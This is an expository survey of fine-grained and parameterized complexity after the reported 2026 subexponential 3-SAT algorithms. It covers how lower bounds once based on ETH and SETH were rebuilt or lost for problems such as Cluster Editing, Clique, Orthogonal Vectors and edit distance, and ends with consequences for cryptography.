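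Linear algebra first reduces the family to at most r + 1 subsets with the same solutions. For the remaining h long clauses, Chen and colleagues add variables z₀, …, z_h. Any true literal in clause j forces z_{j−1} = z_j. They fix z₀ = 0 and count the solutions with z_h = 0, then those with z_h = 1. If every long clause is true, all the z's are equal, so the assignment contributes 1 to the first count and 0 to the second. If clause j is false, flipping z_j and every later z pairs each solution in one count with a solution in the other, so the assignment contributes equally to both. The first count minus the second is therefore the number of valid selections. For the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the counts are six and four, and the two valid selections are {2} and {1, 3}.

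Each formula has at most 2r variables, so the problem takes 2^{O(r log log r/√log r)} time. The same method works for finding the largest induced matching in a graph and for other problems that limit how many chosen neighbours each vertex has.

### When the solution must be connected

Connected Dominating Set asks for a small connected set of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in it. SNP does not cover this problem, because no condition on a constant number of vertices at a time can ensure that the set is connected. The natural encoding gives each chosen vertex its distance from a root and requires it to have a chosen neighbour that is one step closer. Each distance takes about log n bits, so the formula has on the order of n log n variables. For N = n log n, the exponent N log log N/√log N is about n√log n · log log n, which is larger than n, so trying all 2^n sets of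 vertices would be faster than solving the formula.

*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* gives faster exponential algorithms for such problems. Its randomized algorithm for Connected Dominating Set runs in O(1.6991^n) time and polynomial space, improving on the previous record of about 1.8619^n. The paper also gives an O(1.6444^n)-time algorithm for Connected Vertex Cover.

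The n log n variables come from the encoding, however, and a parity argument called Cut&Count avoids them. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) uses it for connectivity problems on graphs of bounded degree. Suppose a chosen set has c connected parts and contains a fixed vertex. If each part is coloured red or blue, with the fixed vertex red, there are 2^{c−1} possible colourings, which is 1 if the set is connected and an even number otherwise. The total number of pairs of a set and a colouring therefore has the same parity as the number of connected sets. The colouring only has to satisfy a local rule, that adjacent chosen vertices have the same colour, so two variables per vertex are enough.

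An even number of connected solutions would still cancel. The standard remedy is to give the vertices random weights, which probably makes the lightest solution unique, and to count separately for each total weight. Chen and colleagues show that checking a total weight needs only O(n) more variables if the weights are polynomially bounded. Their row of z's handles the long clauses that require every vertex to have a chosen neighbour. Together, these steps give a randomized 2^{o(n)} algorithm for Connected Dominating Set. Chen and colleagues cite a manuscript of 29 October 2026 whose title announces a result of this kind. The 1.6991^n algorithm would still be far faster than this one at any realistic input size.

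Wu and Wang (2026), in *Counting Feedback Vertex Sets of All Sizes in Subexponential Time, Conditionally*, dealt with another global condition. A feedback vertex set is a set of vertices whose removal leaves a forest, a graph without cycles. Assuming the contraction theorem in OpenAI's Appendix D, Wu and Wang count these sets, for every size, in

2^{O(n(log log n)²/√log n)}

time. The best earlier algorithm only found a smallest set, and took O(1.6297^n) time. Wu and Wang use an algebraic identity in which selections of edges that contain a cycle cancel.

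Dense graphs need an extra step. A forest on j vertices has fewer than j edges, so fewer than 2j/t of its vertices can have more than t neighbours in the forest. The algorithm guesses these few vertices. If it keeps any other vertex of high degree, it must delete nearly all of that vertex's neighbours, which quickly makes the graph sparse.

The same method counts Hamiltonian cycles and Steiner trees (trees that connect a given set of vertices) in sparse graphs. Counting Hamiltonian cycles in dense graphs remains open, because a solution is a set of edges and using one variable per edge would require too many variables.

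### Cluster Editing

Cluster Editing is the problem of deciding whether at most k edge additions and deletions can turn a graph into separate cliques, groups in which every two vertices are adjacent. It models sorting objects into groups when some of the similarity data is wrong. For more than a decade, the fastest algorithm was Sebastian Böcker's, which takes O(1.62^k) time plus a polynomial in the number of vertices.

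Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen had conjectured that Cluster Editing could be solved in 2^{o(k)} · n^{O(1)} time, because a similar problem on tournaments has such an algorithm. Two groups soon proved that this would contradict ETH, even for graphs in which no vertex has more than six neighbours. The refutation of ETH reopened the question, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (Firbas and Sorge, 2026) proved the conjecture.

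Translating Cluster Editing directly into 3-SAT does not work, because preprocessing leaves O(k) vertices, and assigning each of them to one of up to O(k) groups takes about k log k bits. Firbas and Sorge therefore needed a version of sparsification for Cluster Editing.

The algorithm begins with a search that branches on pairs of adjacent vertices u and v. If a third vertex y is adjacent to u but not to v, putting u and v in the same group requires at least one edit, whichever group y is in. The search branches only when such disagreements require at least r edits in total. It either separates u and v, which uses at least one edit, or merges them into a single vertex, which uses at least r. A path in the search can therefore contain few merges, so there are at most 2^{(4k log r)/r} outcomes. For r = 16 this is 2^k, and for r = 256 it is 2^{k/8}.

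Firbas and Sorge start with weights of +1 for edges and −1 for missing edges. Merging vertices sums the weights between them and another vertex y, so a positive weight can cancel a negative one, and the resulting zero would hide later disagreements. To prevent this, they use a second branching rule that makes all weights odd again after each merge, so none can be zero.

When the search stops, any two vertices that are still adjacent have nearly the same neighbours. Every connected component is therefore either sparse, with fewer than 4r neighbours per vertex, or nearly complete, with fewer than 4r non-neighbours per vertex. The algorithm solves the nearly complete components directly in 2^{O(√k log k)} time. In the sparse components, each vertex belongs to a bounded number of possible small groups, so the formula can use one variable per possible group instead of log k bits per vertex. The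 algorithm guesses the few large groups separately.

If 3-SAT with m clauses takes T(m) time, the whole algorithm takes

2^{O((k log r)/r)} · T(c_r k) · n^{O(1)}

time, where c_r depends only on r. For a fixed r, the new 3-SAT algorithms make the middle factor 2^{o(k)}, and a large enough r makes the exponent of the first factor as small a fraction of k as one likes.

To get a single bound, Firbas and Sorge let r grow with k, but only very slowly because c_r is 2^{O(r² log r)}. The resulting exponent is O(k/s(k)), with

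s(k) = √(log log k)/(log log log k)^{3/2}.

Even if the hidden constant were 1, s(k) would exceed 1 only for k above about 2^(2^983). c₂ is already more than 2^6000. A known reduction from 3-SAT to Cluster Editing has linear blowup, so under SH no algorithm can reduce the exponent to k^{1−ε}. Nobody knows whether Cluster Editing can match the saving for 3-SAT or whether some of the loss is unavoidable.

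### Bounds that depended on a logarithm

Vertex Cover and Cluster Editing are fixed-parameter tractable (FPT), meaning that an algorithm solves them in f(k) · n^c time, where c is a constant and f is any computable function. The running time can grow quickly with the parameter k, but the exponent of n does not depend on k. Clique, the problem of finding k mutually adjacent vertices, is probably not FPT. Trying every set of k vertices takes about n^k time. The class W[1] contains the problems that reduce to Clique in FPT time with a new parameter that depends only on the old one. The conjecture FPT ≠ W[1], the field's analogue of P ≠ NP, is that Clique is not FPT.

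ETH implied this conjecture and also gave more precise bounds. Those with k log k in the exponent are the hardest to recover. The central example is k × k Clique, where the task is to find a clique with one vertex from each row of a k × k grid of vertices. There are k^k = 2^{k log k} ways to choose the vertices, and ETH implied that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^{o(k log k)} time.

The proof encodes several decisions in each row. To colour a graph of 324 vertices with three colours, for example, it divides the vertices into 81 groups of four. Each group has 3^4 = 81 colourings, which become the entries of one row in an 81 × 81 grid. An edge joins two entries in different rows if their colourings are valid together, so a clique with one entry per row is a valid colouring of the whole graph. In general, k rows can represent k log₃ k vertices. A 3-SAT formula of size s becomes a colouring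 problem with O(s) vertices, so k is only O(s/log s).

A 2^{O(k)} algorithm for k × k Clique would therefore solve 3-SAT in 2^{O(s/log s)} time. ETH ruled this out, but SH permits it, as with Graph Homomorphism. Such an algorithm would solve 3-SAT faster than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, whose exponents on such formulas are about s/√log s. SH still rules out 2^{O(k^{1−ε})} time for k × k Clique.

### Szeider's hypothesis

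On 30 October 2026, Stefan Szeider proposed keeping the old bound as an assumption. His k × k Clique Hypothesis states that no deterministic algorithm solves k × k Clique in 2^{o(k log k)} time.

The new algorithms do not obviously refute the assumption that k × k Clique cannot be solved in 2^{o(k log k)} time. Encoding the choice in each row with log k bits gives a formula with k log k variables, but each clause that excludes a non-adjacent pair has 2 log k literals. The algorithms' time bounds in terms of n, the number of variables, hold only for clauses of fixed length. Chen and colleagues handle long clauses with one z variable per clause, and this formula can have about k⁴ clauses.

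According to *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, Szeider also considered using OpenAI's contraction method directly. If P pairs of rows contain a non-adjacent pair of vertices, the network needs about P log k bits. The method divides this by about √log k, giving an exponent of about P√log k, so it runs in 2^{o(k log k)} time only if P is o(k√log k). For k = 1,024, k√log k is about 3,200, but the grid has 523,776 pairs of rows. Brunner and colleagues note that recent faster algorithms for finding k-cliques would only reduce the constant in front of k log k, so they wouldn't refute the hypothesis either.

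The hypothesis restores several old bounds exactly, including those for Clique and for Vertex-Disjoint Paths, the problem of connecting given pairs of vertices by paths that do not meet. For Clique, the restored bound is that no algorithm runs in f(k) · n^{o(k)} time. The proof divides the k rows of the grid into ℓ groups, each with k^{k/ℓ} possible choices. These choices become the vertices of a new graph, in which an ℓ-clique solves the original problem. An algorithm that takes n^{o(ℓ)} time on this graph would solve the original problem in about k^{o(k)} = 2^{o(k log k)} time, which the hypothesis rules out. If ℓ grows slowly enough, the factor f(ℓ) does not matter.

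The evidence for the hypothesis is that the known encodings are too large. This evidence calls for caution, because the obvious encoding of Cluster Editing was also too large, and Firbas and Sorge later found a better one.

### Lower bounds from FPT ≠ W[1]

Hendrik Molter's paper starts from the more established conjecture that Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable. SAT is the easiest way to see the method. The search for a clique of size 10 in a graph with 1,024 vertices can be written as a formula with 100 variables, split into ten blocks of ten bits, with each block naming one vertex. Clauses rule out every case where two blocks name equal or non-adjacent vertices. An algorithm that took 2^{p/10} time on p variables would need only 2^{10} = 1,024 steps, the same as the number of vertices in the graph.

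Whether a graph with n vertices has a clique of size k can be expressed as a SAT formula with about k log n variables. Suppose SAT on p variables could be solved in time 2^o(p). For each k, once p was large enough, the exponent would be below p/k, which is about log n, so the running time would be about n, up to a polynomial factor. For smaller p, the time would depend only on k. Clique would then be fixed-parameter tractable, so no such algorithm exists if FPT ≠ W[1]. The October algorithms do not contradict this, because the clauses in these formulas grow longer as the graph grows.

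Molter states the principle for any problem with a parameter p to which Clique has an FPT reduction with φ(p) ≤ g(k)(1 + log n), where g is computable. If FPT ≠ W[1], no deterministic algorithm solves such a problem in 2^{o(φ(p))} time, up to a polynomial factor. Taking φ(p) = p log p yields the kind of bound that SH cannot give. If p ≤ a log n + g(k) for a constant a, the same assumption rules out even 2^{O(p)} time.

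The "o" must be effective, meaning that one can compute how large p must be before the exponent falls below any given fraction of φ(p). Otherwise, the part of the running time that depends on k might not be computable, and the definition of FPT requires it to be. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum had already used such conditions to distinguish versions of ETH and of fixed-parameter tractability in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*. Ordinary running times meet this requirement. For example, an exponent of p/√log₂ p is below p/j once p exceeds 2^{j²}.

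This approach can recover a lower bound based on treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. On graphs of treewidth t, a standard algorithm finds a largest independent set in 2^t time, up to a polynomial factor. Because t is less than N, the number of vertices, ETH ruled out 2^{o(t)} time by ruling out 2^{o(N)} time. The bound in N is now false, but the bound in t still holds if FPT ≠ W[1], because the new proof uses graphs whose treewidth is only about log N, where a 2^{o(N)} algorithm doesn't help.

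This table gives the position for several well-known bounds, leaving out polynomial factors. The bounds under FPT ≠ W[1] assume an effective "o".

| Problem and parameter | Ruled out under ETH | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover, size k; Cluster Editing, k edits | 2^{o(k)} | Such algorithms exist; SH rules out 2^{O(k^{1−ε})} |
| Vertex Cover on planar graphs, size k | 2^{o(√k)} | Open; SH rules out 2^{O(k^{1/2−ε})} |
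| Independent Set, treewidth t | 2^{o(t)} | Holds if FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Chromatic Number (fewest colours), treewidth t | 2^{o(t log t)} | Holds if FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Vertex-Disjoint Paths, width p of a given path decomposition | 2^{o(p log p)} | Holds if FPT ≠ W[1], or under Szeider's hypothesis |
| Chromatic Number, size p of the smallest vertex cover | 2^{o(p log p)} | FPT ≠ W[1] rules out 2^{O(p)} |
| Closest String: find a string within distance d of every given string | 2^{o(d log d)} | FPT ≠ W[1] rules out 2^{o(d)} |
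| Dominating Set, size k | f(k) · n^{o(k)} | Holds if FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Clique, size k | f(k) · n^{o(k)} | Holds under Szeider's hypothesis |

Molter proved seven of the new bounds from scratch, including those for Vertex-Disjoint Paths and for Chromatic Number with a small vertex cover, and derived others from published reductions. The new bound for Binary Distinct Vectors, the problem of finding p columns of a binary table that distinguish all its rows, is stronger than the one it replaces. The old bound ruled out 2^{O(2^{γp})} time for every γ below 1/2, assuming ETH, and the new one rules it out for every γ below 1, assuming FPT ≠ W[1].

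The approach is less useful for bounds stated in terms of the number of vertices, as most bounds for planar graphs are. The reduction would have to compress a search through an n-vertex graph into a graph with only about a power of log n vertices. SH therefore remains the main replacement for planar problems.

The lower bound for Clique, which rules out f(k) · n^{o(k)} time, also depended on ETH. *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* calls this bound a key result of parameterized complexity and uses it to show that certain database queries and constraint problems need nearly exhaustive search. FPT ≠ W[1] rules out only a fixed power of n, so it permits, for example, n^{√k} time. SH rules out f(k) · n^{√k} time if f does not grow too fast. Splitting a colouring problem with s vertices into k = s^δ groups, as in the grid construction, gives a Clique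 problem on a graph with about 3^{s/k} vertices. A Clique algorithm that takes 2^{k^a} · n^{k^{1−ε}} time, for constants a and ε > 0, would then solve the colouring problem in time with an exponent of about s^{δa} + s^{1−δε}. With δ below 1/a, this would refute SH. The argument does not apply if f(k) is much larger.

ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one reason to believe that the two classes differ. The class M[1], which lies inside W[1], contains problems such as 3-SAT on formulas with k log n variables, where n is the length of the padded input. The new algorithms solve this problem in FPT time, and a known equivalence then gives FPT = M[1]. Researchers had asked whether M[1] = W[1]. A proof that they are equal would show that Clique is fixed-parameter tractable, and every bound in the table that depends on FPT ≠ W[1] or on Szeider's hypothesis would lose its support.

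## The fall of SETH and the lower bounds inside polynomial time

Researchers used SETH, but not ETH, to argue that certain problems with quadratic algorithms cannot be solved much faster. The best-known example is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The textbook algorithm fills in a table with one entry for every pair of prefixes, so it takes about N² steps on two strings of N letters. For strings of a billion letters, that is 10^18 steps, while an N^{1.5} algorithm would need about 3 × 10^13. P ≠ NP does not rule out such an algorithm, because both running times are polynomial.

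Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that, under SETH, no algorithm computes edit distance in O(N^{2−η}) time for any constant η > 0. Their proof turns a formula with n variables into strings of about 2^{n/2} letters. A quadratic algorithm takes about 2^n steps on these strings, as exhaustive search does on the formula, so an O(N^{2−η}) algorithm would beat exhaustive search.

### From formulas to vectors and strings

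The argument uses a problem called Orthogonal Vectors (OV). The input is two lists of q vectors, each with d coordinates that are 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether some vector from the first list is orthogonal to one from the second, meaning that no coordinate is 1 in both. Comparing every pair takes about q²d steps.

Ryan Williams reduced SAT to this problem in 2005. The reduction splits the variables into two halves and lists all 2^{n/2} assignments to each half. Each partial assignment becomes a vector with one coordinate per clause, which is 0 if the partial assignment satisfies the clause and 1 otherwise. If two vectors, one from each half, both have a 1 in some coordinate, neither partial assignment satisfies that clause, so their inner product is the number of clauses that the combined assignment violates. It is zero exactly when the combined assignment satisfies the formula.

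For the example formula from the first section, (x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z), put x in one part and y and z in the other. These are the vectors and their inner products:

| | y, z = 00: (1, 0, 0) | y, z = 01: (0, 0, 0) | y, z = 10: (0, 1, 0) | y, z = 11: (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0: (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 1: (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The five zeros are the five satisfying assignments.

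If an algorithm solved OV in q^{2−η} time, up to a polynomial factor in d, then with q = 2^{n/2} and d = m it would solve k-SAT in 2^{(1−η/2)n} time, up to a polynomial factor in m. The saving η/2 would be the same for every k, but under SETH no fixed saving works for every k. Sparsification strengthens this conclusion by reducing the number of clauses to O(n), so that the vectors need only O(log q) coordinates. The usual OV hypothesis is about this low-dimensional case: for every η > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves OV with c log q coordinates in q^{2−η} time.

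Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, follows the chain from there to edit distance through a reduction by Karl Bringmann and Marvin Künnemann. It encodes each coordinate as a short string, chosen so that aligning two 1s takes more edits than aligning any other pair. It joins these strings into one string per vector, then joins the vector strings into one long string per list. The edit distance between the two long strings is below a certain threshold exactly when the lists contain an orthogonal pair. The long strings have length O(qd) and take O(qd) time to write down. An O(N^{1.9}) algorithm for edit distance would therefore solve k-SAT in 2^{0.95n} time, up to a polynomial factor. An algorithm that improved on N² by only a power of log N would not contradict SETH.

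### What the refutation breaks

The reductions in this chain are still correct, but SETH, the assumption they start from, is false. The new algorithms solve k-SAT in 2^{o(n)} time for every fixed k, so a 2^{0.95n} algorithm would no longer be surprising.

The reductions turn formulas into vectors and vectors into strings, so they cannot turn a fast SAT algorithm into a fast algorithm for OV or edit distance. Translating OV back into SAT does not help either. A formula can use 2 log₂ q variables to choose the two vectors and 2d more for their coordinates, but it also needs clauses that encode the lists, such as "if the chosen vector is number i, then its coordinate j is 0". Each of these clauses has log₂ q + 1 literals, while the new algorithms need clauses of bounded length. Splitting them into short clauses would add more than q variables, and the resulting running time of 2^{q/√log q} is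 far worse than q².

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* confirms that nobody has obtained a faster OV algorithm from the new results. For vectors with c log q coordinates, the best known algorithm, by Abboud, Williams and Yu, takes q^{2−1/O(log c)} time. The saving in the exponent tends to zero as c grows, as the OV hypothesis predicts.

Some problems did become easier because they were equivalent to SETH, not merely hard under it. In *On Problems as Hard as CNF-SAT*, Cygan, Dell and colleagues (2011) proved such equivalences for Hitting Set, which asks for a small set of elements that includes at least one from every given set, and for Set Splitting, which asks for a two-colouring of the elements that leaves no given set in a single colour. If the given sets have at most k elements, then as k grows, the best possible exponents for both problems approach the same limit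 as those for k-SAT. That limit is now zero, so both problems have subexponential algorithms for every fixed k.

### Orthogonal Vectors as a hypothesis of its own

The simplest repair is to assume the OV hypothesis directly. Every lower bound derived from SETH through OV then still holds, including the one for edit distance.

A version with k lists, called k-OV, does the same for Dominating Set, which asks for k vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour among them. Mihai Pătraşcu and Williams showed that, if SETH holds, no algorithm solves this problem on graphs with N vertices in O(N^{k−ε}) time, for any k ≥ 3 and ε > 0. Fischer, Künnemann and Redzic later derived the same bound from the hypothesis that k-OV takes about q^k time.

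The OV hypothesis now has much less evidence behind it, because SETH was the main reason to believe it. The version for vectors with more coordinates also followed from the Hyperclique Hypothesis, which researchers refuted in November 2026.

Unconditional lower bounds exist only for restricted kinds of computation. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* proves that circuits with a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or" gates need at least q^{k−ε} gates to solve k-OV when the number of coordinates in each vector is a sufficiently large power of log q. Exhaustive search is a three-layer circuit of this type, so no such circuit does much better. But these circuits are very bad at arithmetic, and need exponentially many gates just to decide whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. The algorithms that refuted other hypotheses in the autumn of 2026 relied on adding numbers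 and cancelling terms. The bound therefore does little to rule out the methods most likely to produce a faster OV algorithm.

### Clauses of unlimited length

Another possible replacement for SETH is the hypothesis of Cygan and colleagues that SAT with clauses of any length cannot be solved in 2^{(1−ε)n} · m^{O(1)} time for any constant ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues point out that the factor m^{O(1)} is essential. There are 3^n possible clauses on n variables, so just reading a formula can take more than 2^n steps. SETH implies this hypothesis, but nobody has proved the converse. Because SETH is false, a proof of the converse would now refute the hypothesis.

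The new algorithms leave it open because their running times grow with the clause length k. The exponent in Anthropic's algorithm grows as k², so it is below n only when k is below roughly (log n)^{1/4}. For clauses of length log n, the bound is worse than exhaustive search.

Splitting the variables in half works for clauses of any length, so the hypothesis still implies the lower bounds for OV and edit distance. An OV algorithm that took q^{2−η} · d^{O(1)} time for every d would solve SAT in 2^{(1−η/2)n} · m^{O(1)} time, which the hypothesis rules out. The reduction to edit distance produces strings of length N = O(2^{n/2}m), so an O(N^{2−η}) algorithm would solve SAT within the same time bound.

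The low-dimensional form of OV does not follow, however, because the vectors have one coordinate per clause and sparsification is not available to reduce the number of clauses. For example, the only hard formulas might be ones with 2^{√n} clauses, whose vectors have more coordinates than any fixed power of log q. Cygan and colleagues cite evidence that sparsification may be impossible for clauses of unlimited length, so they adopted SETH instead.

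The hypothesis does limit the dimension a little. If a formula has more than 2^{δn/2} clauses, for some constant δ > 0, then 2^n is less than m^{2/δ} and exhaustive search takes time polynomial in m, so these formulas are not the hard ones. The hypothesis therefore implies that OV takes nearly quadratic time even for vectors with at most q^δ coordinates, however small the constant δ is. This is enough for the edit distance lower bound, but not for lower bounds that start from vectors with O(log q) coordinates.

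The same shortage of sparse formulas makes the hypothesis a poor replacement for ETH. A reduction that creates a few vertices per clause might turn a formula with n variables into a graph with 2^{√n} vertices, which would give only a very weak lower bound.

Zhou uses a more specific hypothesis, from a 2026 paper by Wen Fang and colleagues, to get closer to the low-dimensional form. The hypothesis covers a family of formulas with about n^{2+ε} clauses, each with about (1+ε) log₂ n literals, for a fixed ε > 0. Each formula has exactly one satisfying assignment or none. The unsatisfiable formulas are made from satisfiable ones by replacing a redundant clause with a clause on the same variables that the only solution violates. The hypothesis is that no deterministic algorithm can tell the two kinds apart in 2^{(1−δ)n} time for any constant δ > 0.

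These formulas give vectors with about (log q)^{2+ε} coordinates, and Zhou derives the quadratic lower bounds for edit distance and related string problems from them. But this hypothesis is easier to refute than the one for unlimited clause length. A deterministic algorithm that beat exhaustive search on all formulas would also beat it on this family, while one that exploited the family's unusual structure would refute only Zhou's premise.

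### Other hypotheses refuted in October and November 2026

Several other hypotheses of this kind were disproved within weeks of SETH. In the table, N counts the vertices or numbers in the input, and ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which is now known to be at most 2.25.

| Problem | Time the hypothesis required, roughly | Time now known |
|---|---|---|
| Max-3-SAT with O(n) clauses | 2^n | 2^{O(n/√log n)} |
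| Max-3-SAT with any number of clauses | 2^n | 2^{(1−δ)n}, for a tiny constant δ |
| Clique with k vertices | N^{ωk/3} | N^{(ω/3−c)k}, for a constant c > 0 and large k |
| 3SUM | N² | N^{1.9992} |
| All-pairs shortest paths | N³ | N^{2.9995} |

Only the first row follows from the refutation of ETH. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams proposed the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, that Max-3-SAT takes nearly 2^n time even when the number of clauses m is proportional to the number of variables n. A circuit with O(m) gates can test whether an assignment satisfies at least t clauses by evaluating every clause, counting the satisfied ones and comparing the count with t. The Tseitin encoding turns this circuit into a 3-SAT formula with O(n) variables, and trying every t multiplies the time by at most m + 1. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* notes that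 neither company's paper mentions this consequence.

If the formula has about n³ clauses, the circuit has about n³ gates and the method fails. Alman, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* that the method would then help only if 3-SAT took less than about 2^{n^{1/3}} time. They instead refuted the general Max-3-SAT hypothesis using hypergraphs whose edges are sets of three vertices. A 4-hyperclique is a set of four vertices in which every three form an edge, and exhaustive search finds one among N vertices in about N^4 steps.

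An older reduction by Williams connects hyperclique to Max-3-SAT. It divides the variables into four groups and makes a vertex for each of the 2^{n/4} assignments to each group. Every clause involves at most three groups, so the reduction assigns it to a set of three groups that contains its variables. It then guesses how many satisfied clauses each of the four sets contributes to the total. Three vertices from different groups form an edge if they satisfy exactly the guessed number of the clauses assigned to their set. A 4-hyperclique then gives a full assignment with the guessed total. There are only polynomially many guesses, so an N^{4−ε} algorithm for hypercliques solves Max-3-SAT in about 2^{(1−ε/4)n} time.

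Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, gives such an algorithm, which runs in O(N^{3.99999}) time, without trying to optimize the exponent. This yields a running time of about 2^{0.9999975n} for Max-3-SAT. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis for edges of three vertices. Researchers had believed the hypothesis partly because any algorithm that combines the four tables of edges in one fixed order needs on the order of N^4 steps. Fischer's algorithm writes the count as a signed sum and chooses the faster of two orders for each term. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm uses the same strategy when it merges rows for some terms and columns for others.

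### Clique

The k-Clique hypothesis concerned an algorithm that Jaroslav Nešetřil and Svatopluk Poljak published in 1985. The algorithm divides the k vertices of a clique into three groups, treats each clique of k/3 vertices as a single node and uses fast matrix multiplication to look for triangles among these nodes. A graph with N vertices yields at most N^{k/3} nodes, so the algorithm takes about N^{ωk/3} steps. *Finding Small Satisfying Assignments Faster Than Brute Force* (2020) states the hypothesis as the claim that no algorithm can reduce the factor ω/3 in the exponent by a constant for all k.

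In November 2026, Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir refuted it. According to Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof (2026), in *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^{5.97}) time and O(log n) space*, their algorithm counts k-cliques in N^{(ω/3−c)k} time for every sufficiently large fixed k, where c > 0 depends on neither k nor ω. This does not follow from the subexponential SAT algorithms, but it uses a similar way of rewriting equality tests. Jabal Ameli and colleagues use this version, where x′ and y′ are copies of x and y:

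[x = x′][y = y′] = [x = y′][y = x′] + ([x = x′][y = y′] − [x = y′][y = x′]).

The first term on the right matches each value with the other's copy. The correction in parentheses is 0 if x = y; otherwise, it is 1 if the copies match and −1 if they match after a swap. The correction therefore needs only one product for each unordered pair of different values, about half as many as the original test needs for ordered pairs.

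Jabal Ameli and colleagues write the vertex names as strings and apply the identity to every position, which gives one term for each choice of positions to swap. Their algorithm evaluates each term by the faster of two methods. Splitting a term into separate sums is fast when it has few swaps, and evaluating it directly is fast when it has many, because the swapped equalities leave few combinations to check. The algorithm counts 6-cliques in O(N^{5.97}) time with only O(log N) memory. Trying all sets of six vertices needs equally little memory but takes about N^6 steps. Nešetřil and Poljak's algorithm takes only about N^{4.5} steps but has to store large tables.

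The new exponents are still proportional to k, so they do not refute the much weaker lower bound for Clique, that no algorithm solves it in f(k) · N^{o(k)} time. That bound now depends on Szeider's k × k Clique Hypothesis.

### 3SUM, shortest paths and Set Cover

The hypotheses for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths had been as important as SETH in this field, but neither depended on it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both earlier in October with an algorithm that Claude found. Known reductions turn both problems into deciding which edges of a sparse graph lie in a triangle. A matrix product contains the answers, but computing all its entries takes too long, so the new algorithm skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries.

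For a billion numbers, reducing the running time from N² to N^{1.9992} saves less than 2 per cent, even ignoring overhead. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different algorithm and extended the refutation to sums of k numbers for every odd k.

A reduction from one problem to another turns a faster algorithm for the second into a faster algorithm for the first, but not the reverse. Researchers had reduced 3SUM and shortest paths to the triangle problem to show that the triangle problem was hard. Once a faster algorithm for it was found, the same reductions gave faster algorithms for both. The reductions to OV and edit distance start from SAT, so the new SAT algorithms give no comparable speedups for those two problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list seven classic problems that had resisted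 improvement, and their method speeds up all of them except OV and SAT with clauses of unlimited length.

The Set Cover Conjecture is still open. Set Cover is the problem of finding at most t of the given sets that together contain all N elements. The conjecture says that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves the problem in (2−ε)^N time when each set has at most k elements. Cygan and colleagues showed that it implies tight lower bounds for Subset Sum and Steiner Tree, among other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* still used it as a premise in November 2026.

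The refutation of SETH removed some indirect evidence for the conjecture, although SETH was never known to imply it. Cygan and colleagues had proved that computing the parity of the number of set covers takes nearly 2^N time if and only if a parity version of SETH holds. The new algorithms count satisfying assignments exactly, so the parity version is also false, and the parity of the number of covers can be computed with a fixed saving in the exponent for every k. This does not solve Set Cover, which asks for a cover with at most t sets, because the parity is for covers of all sizes.

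Alman, Li and Pratt's best algorithm for Set Cover, in *An algorithm for k-set cover* (2026), takes 2^{(1−1/k+O(1/k^{3/2}))N} time. Its saving shrinks as the sets grow, just as the savings for k-SAT did before October. They also point out that the Set Cover Conjecture is false if Volker Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture is true, because Set Cover would then have a 1.89^N algorithm for every fixed k. Strassen's conjecture generalizes the conjecture that ω = 2.

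## What the result means for cryptography

The disproof of ETH does not weaken any encryption in use. At real key sizes, the new algorithms take far longer than trying every key. The disproof matters for theory because it shows that functions with very small circuits cannot be as hard to invert as cryptographers could previously have hoped.

### Random keys and worst-case formulas

A cipher is secure only if an attacker fails on nearly every key, so its security depends on how hard a particular problem is on random instances. For example, the problem may be to recover a random key from a message and its encryption. ETH was a claim about the worst case. It implied that some 3-SAT formulas take exponential time to solve, but those formulas could have been so rare that nobody would ever generate one. Even a proof of ETH would therefore not have shown that any cipher was secure.

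Most of cryptography needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Nobody knew how to build one from ETH alone. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* shows that ETH would imply one-way functions under extra conditions, which involve reductions that discard information about the original formula. Because ETH is false, that result no longer gives any reason to believe in one-way functions. The paper's general theorem still applies to problems other than k-SAT.

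A fast worst-case algorithm works on every instance, including random ones, so the new algorithms can in principle be used to attack any cipher. Whether an attack is practical depends on how long it takes.

### What an attacker gains

The answer follows from the published bounds, although the calculation here is a derivation and not a result from the cryptographic literature. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes a function f on n-bit inputs, and an attacker who knows y wants an x with f(x) = y. For a cipher, x is the key and y is the encryption of a message the attacker already knows. The Tseitin encoding turns the equation into a 3-SAT formula with n + s variables and O(s) clauses. For formulas with this few clauses, as Dias and Lima note, OpenAI's theorem gives its better bound, which here is

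2^{O(s/√log s)}.

The algorithm only counts solutions, but an attacker can find one by running it n times. The attacker sets the first bit of x to 0 and counts the solutions. If there are none, the bit must be 1. The attacker then fixes that bit and moves on to the next.

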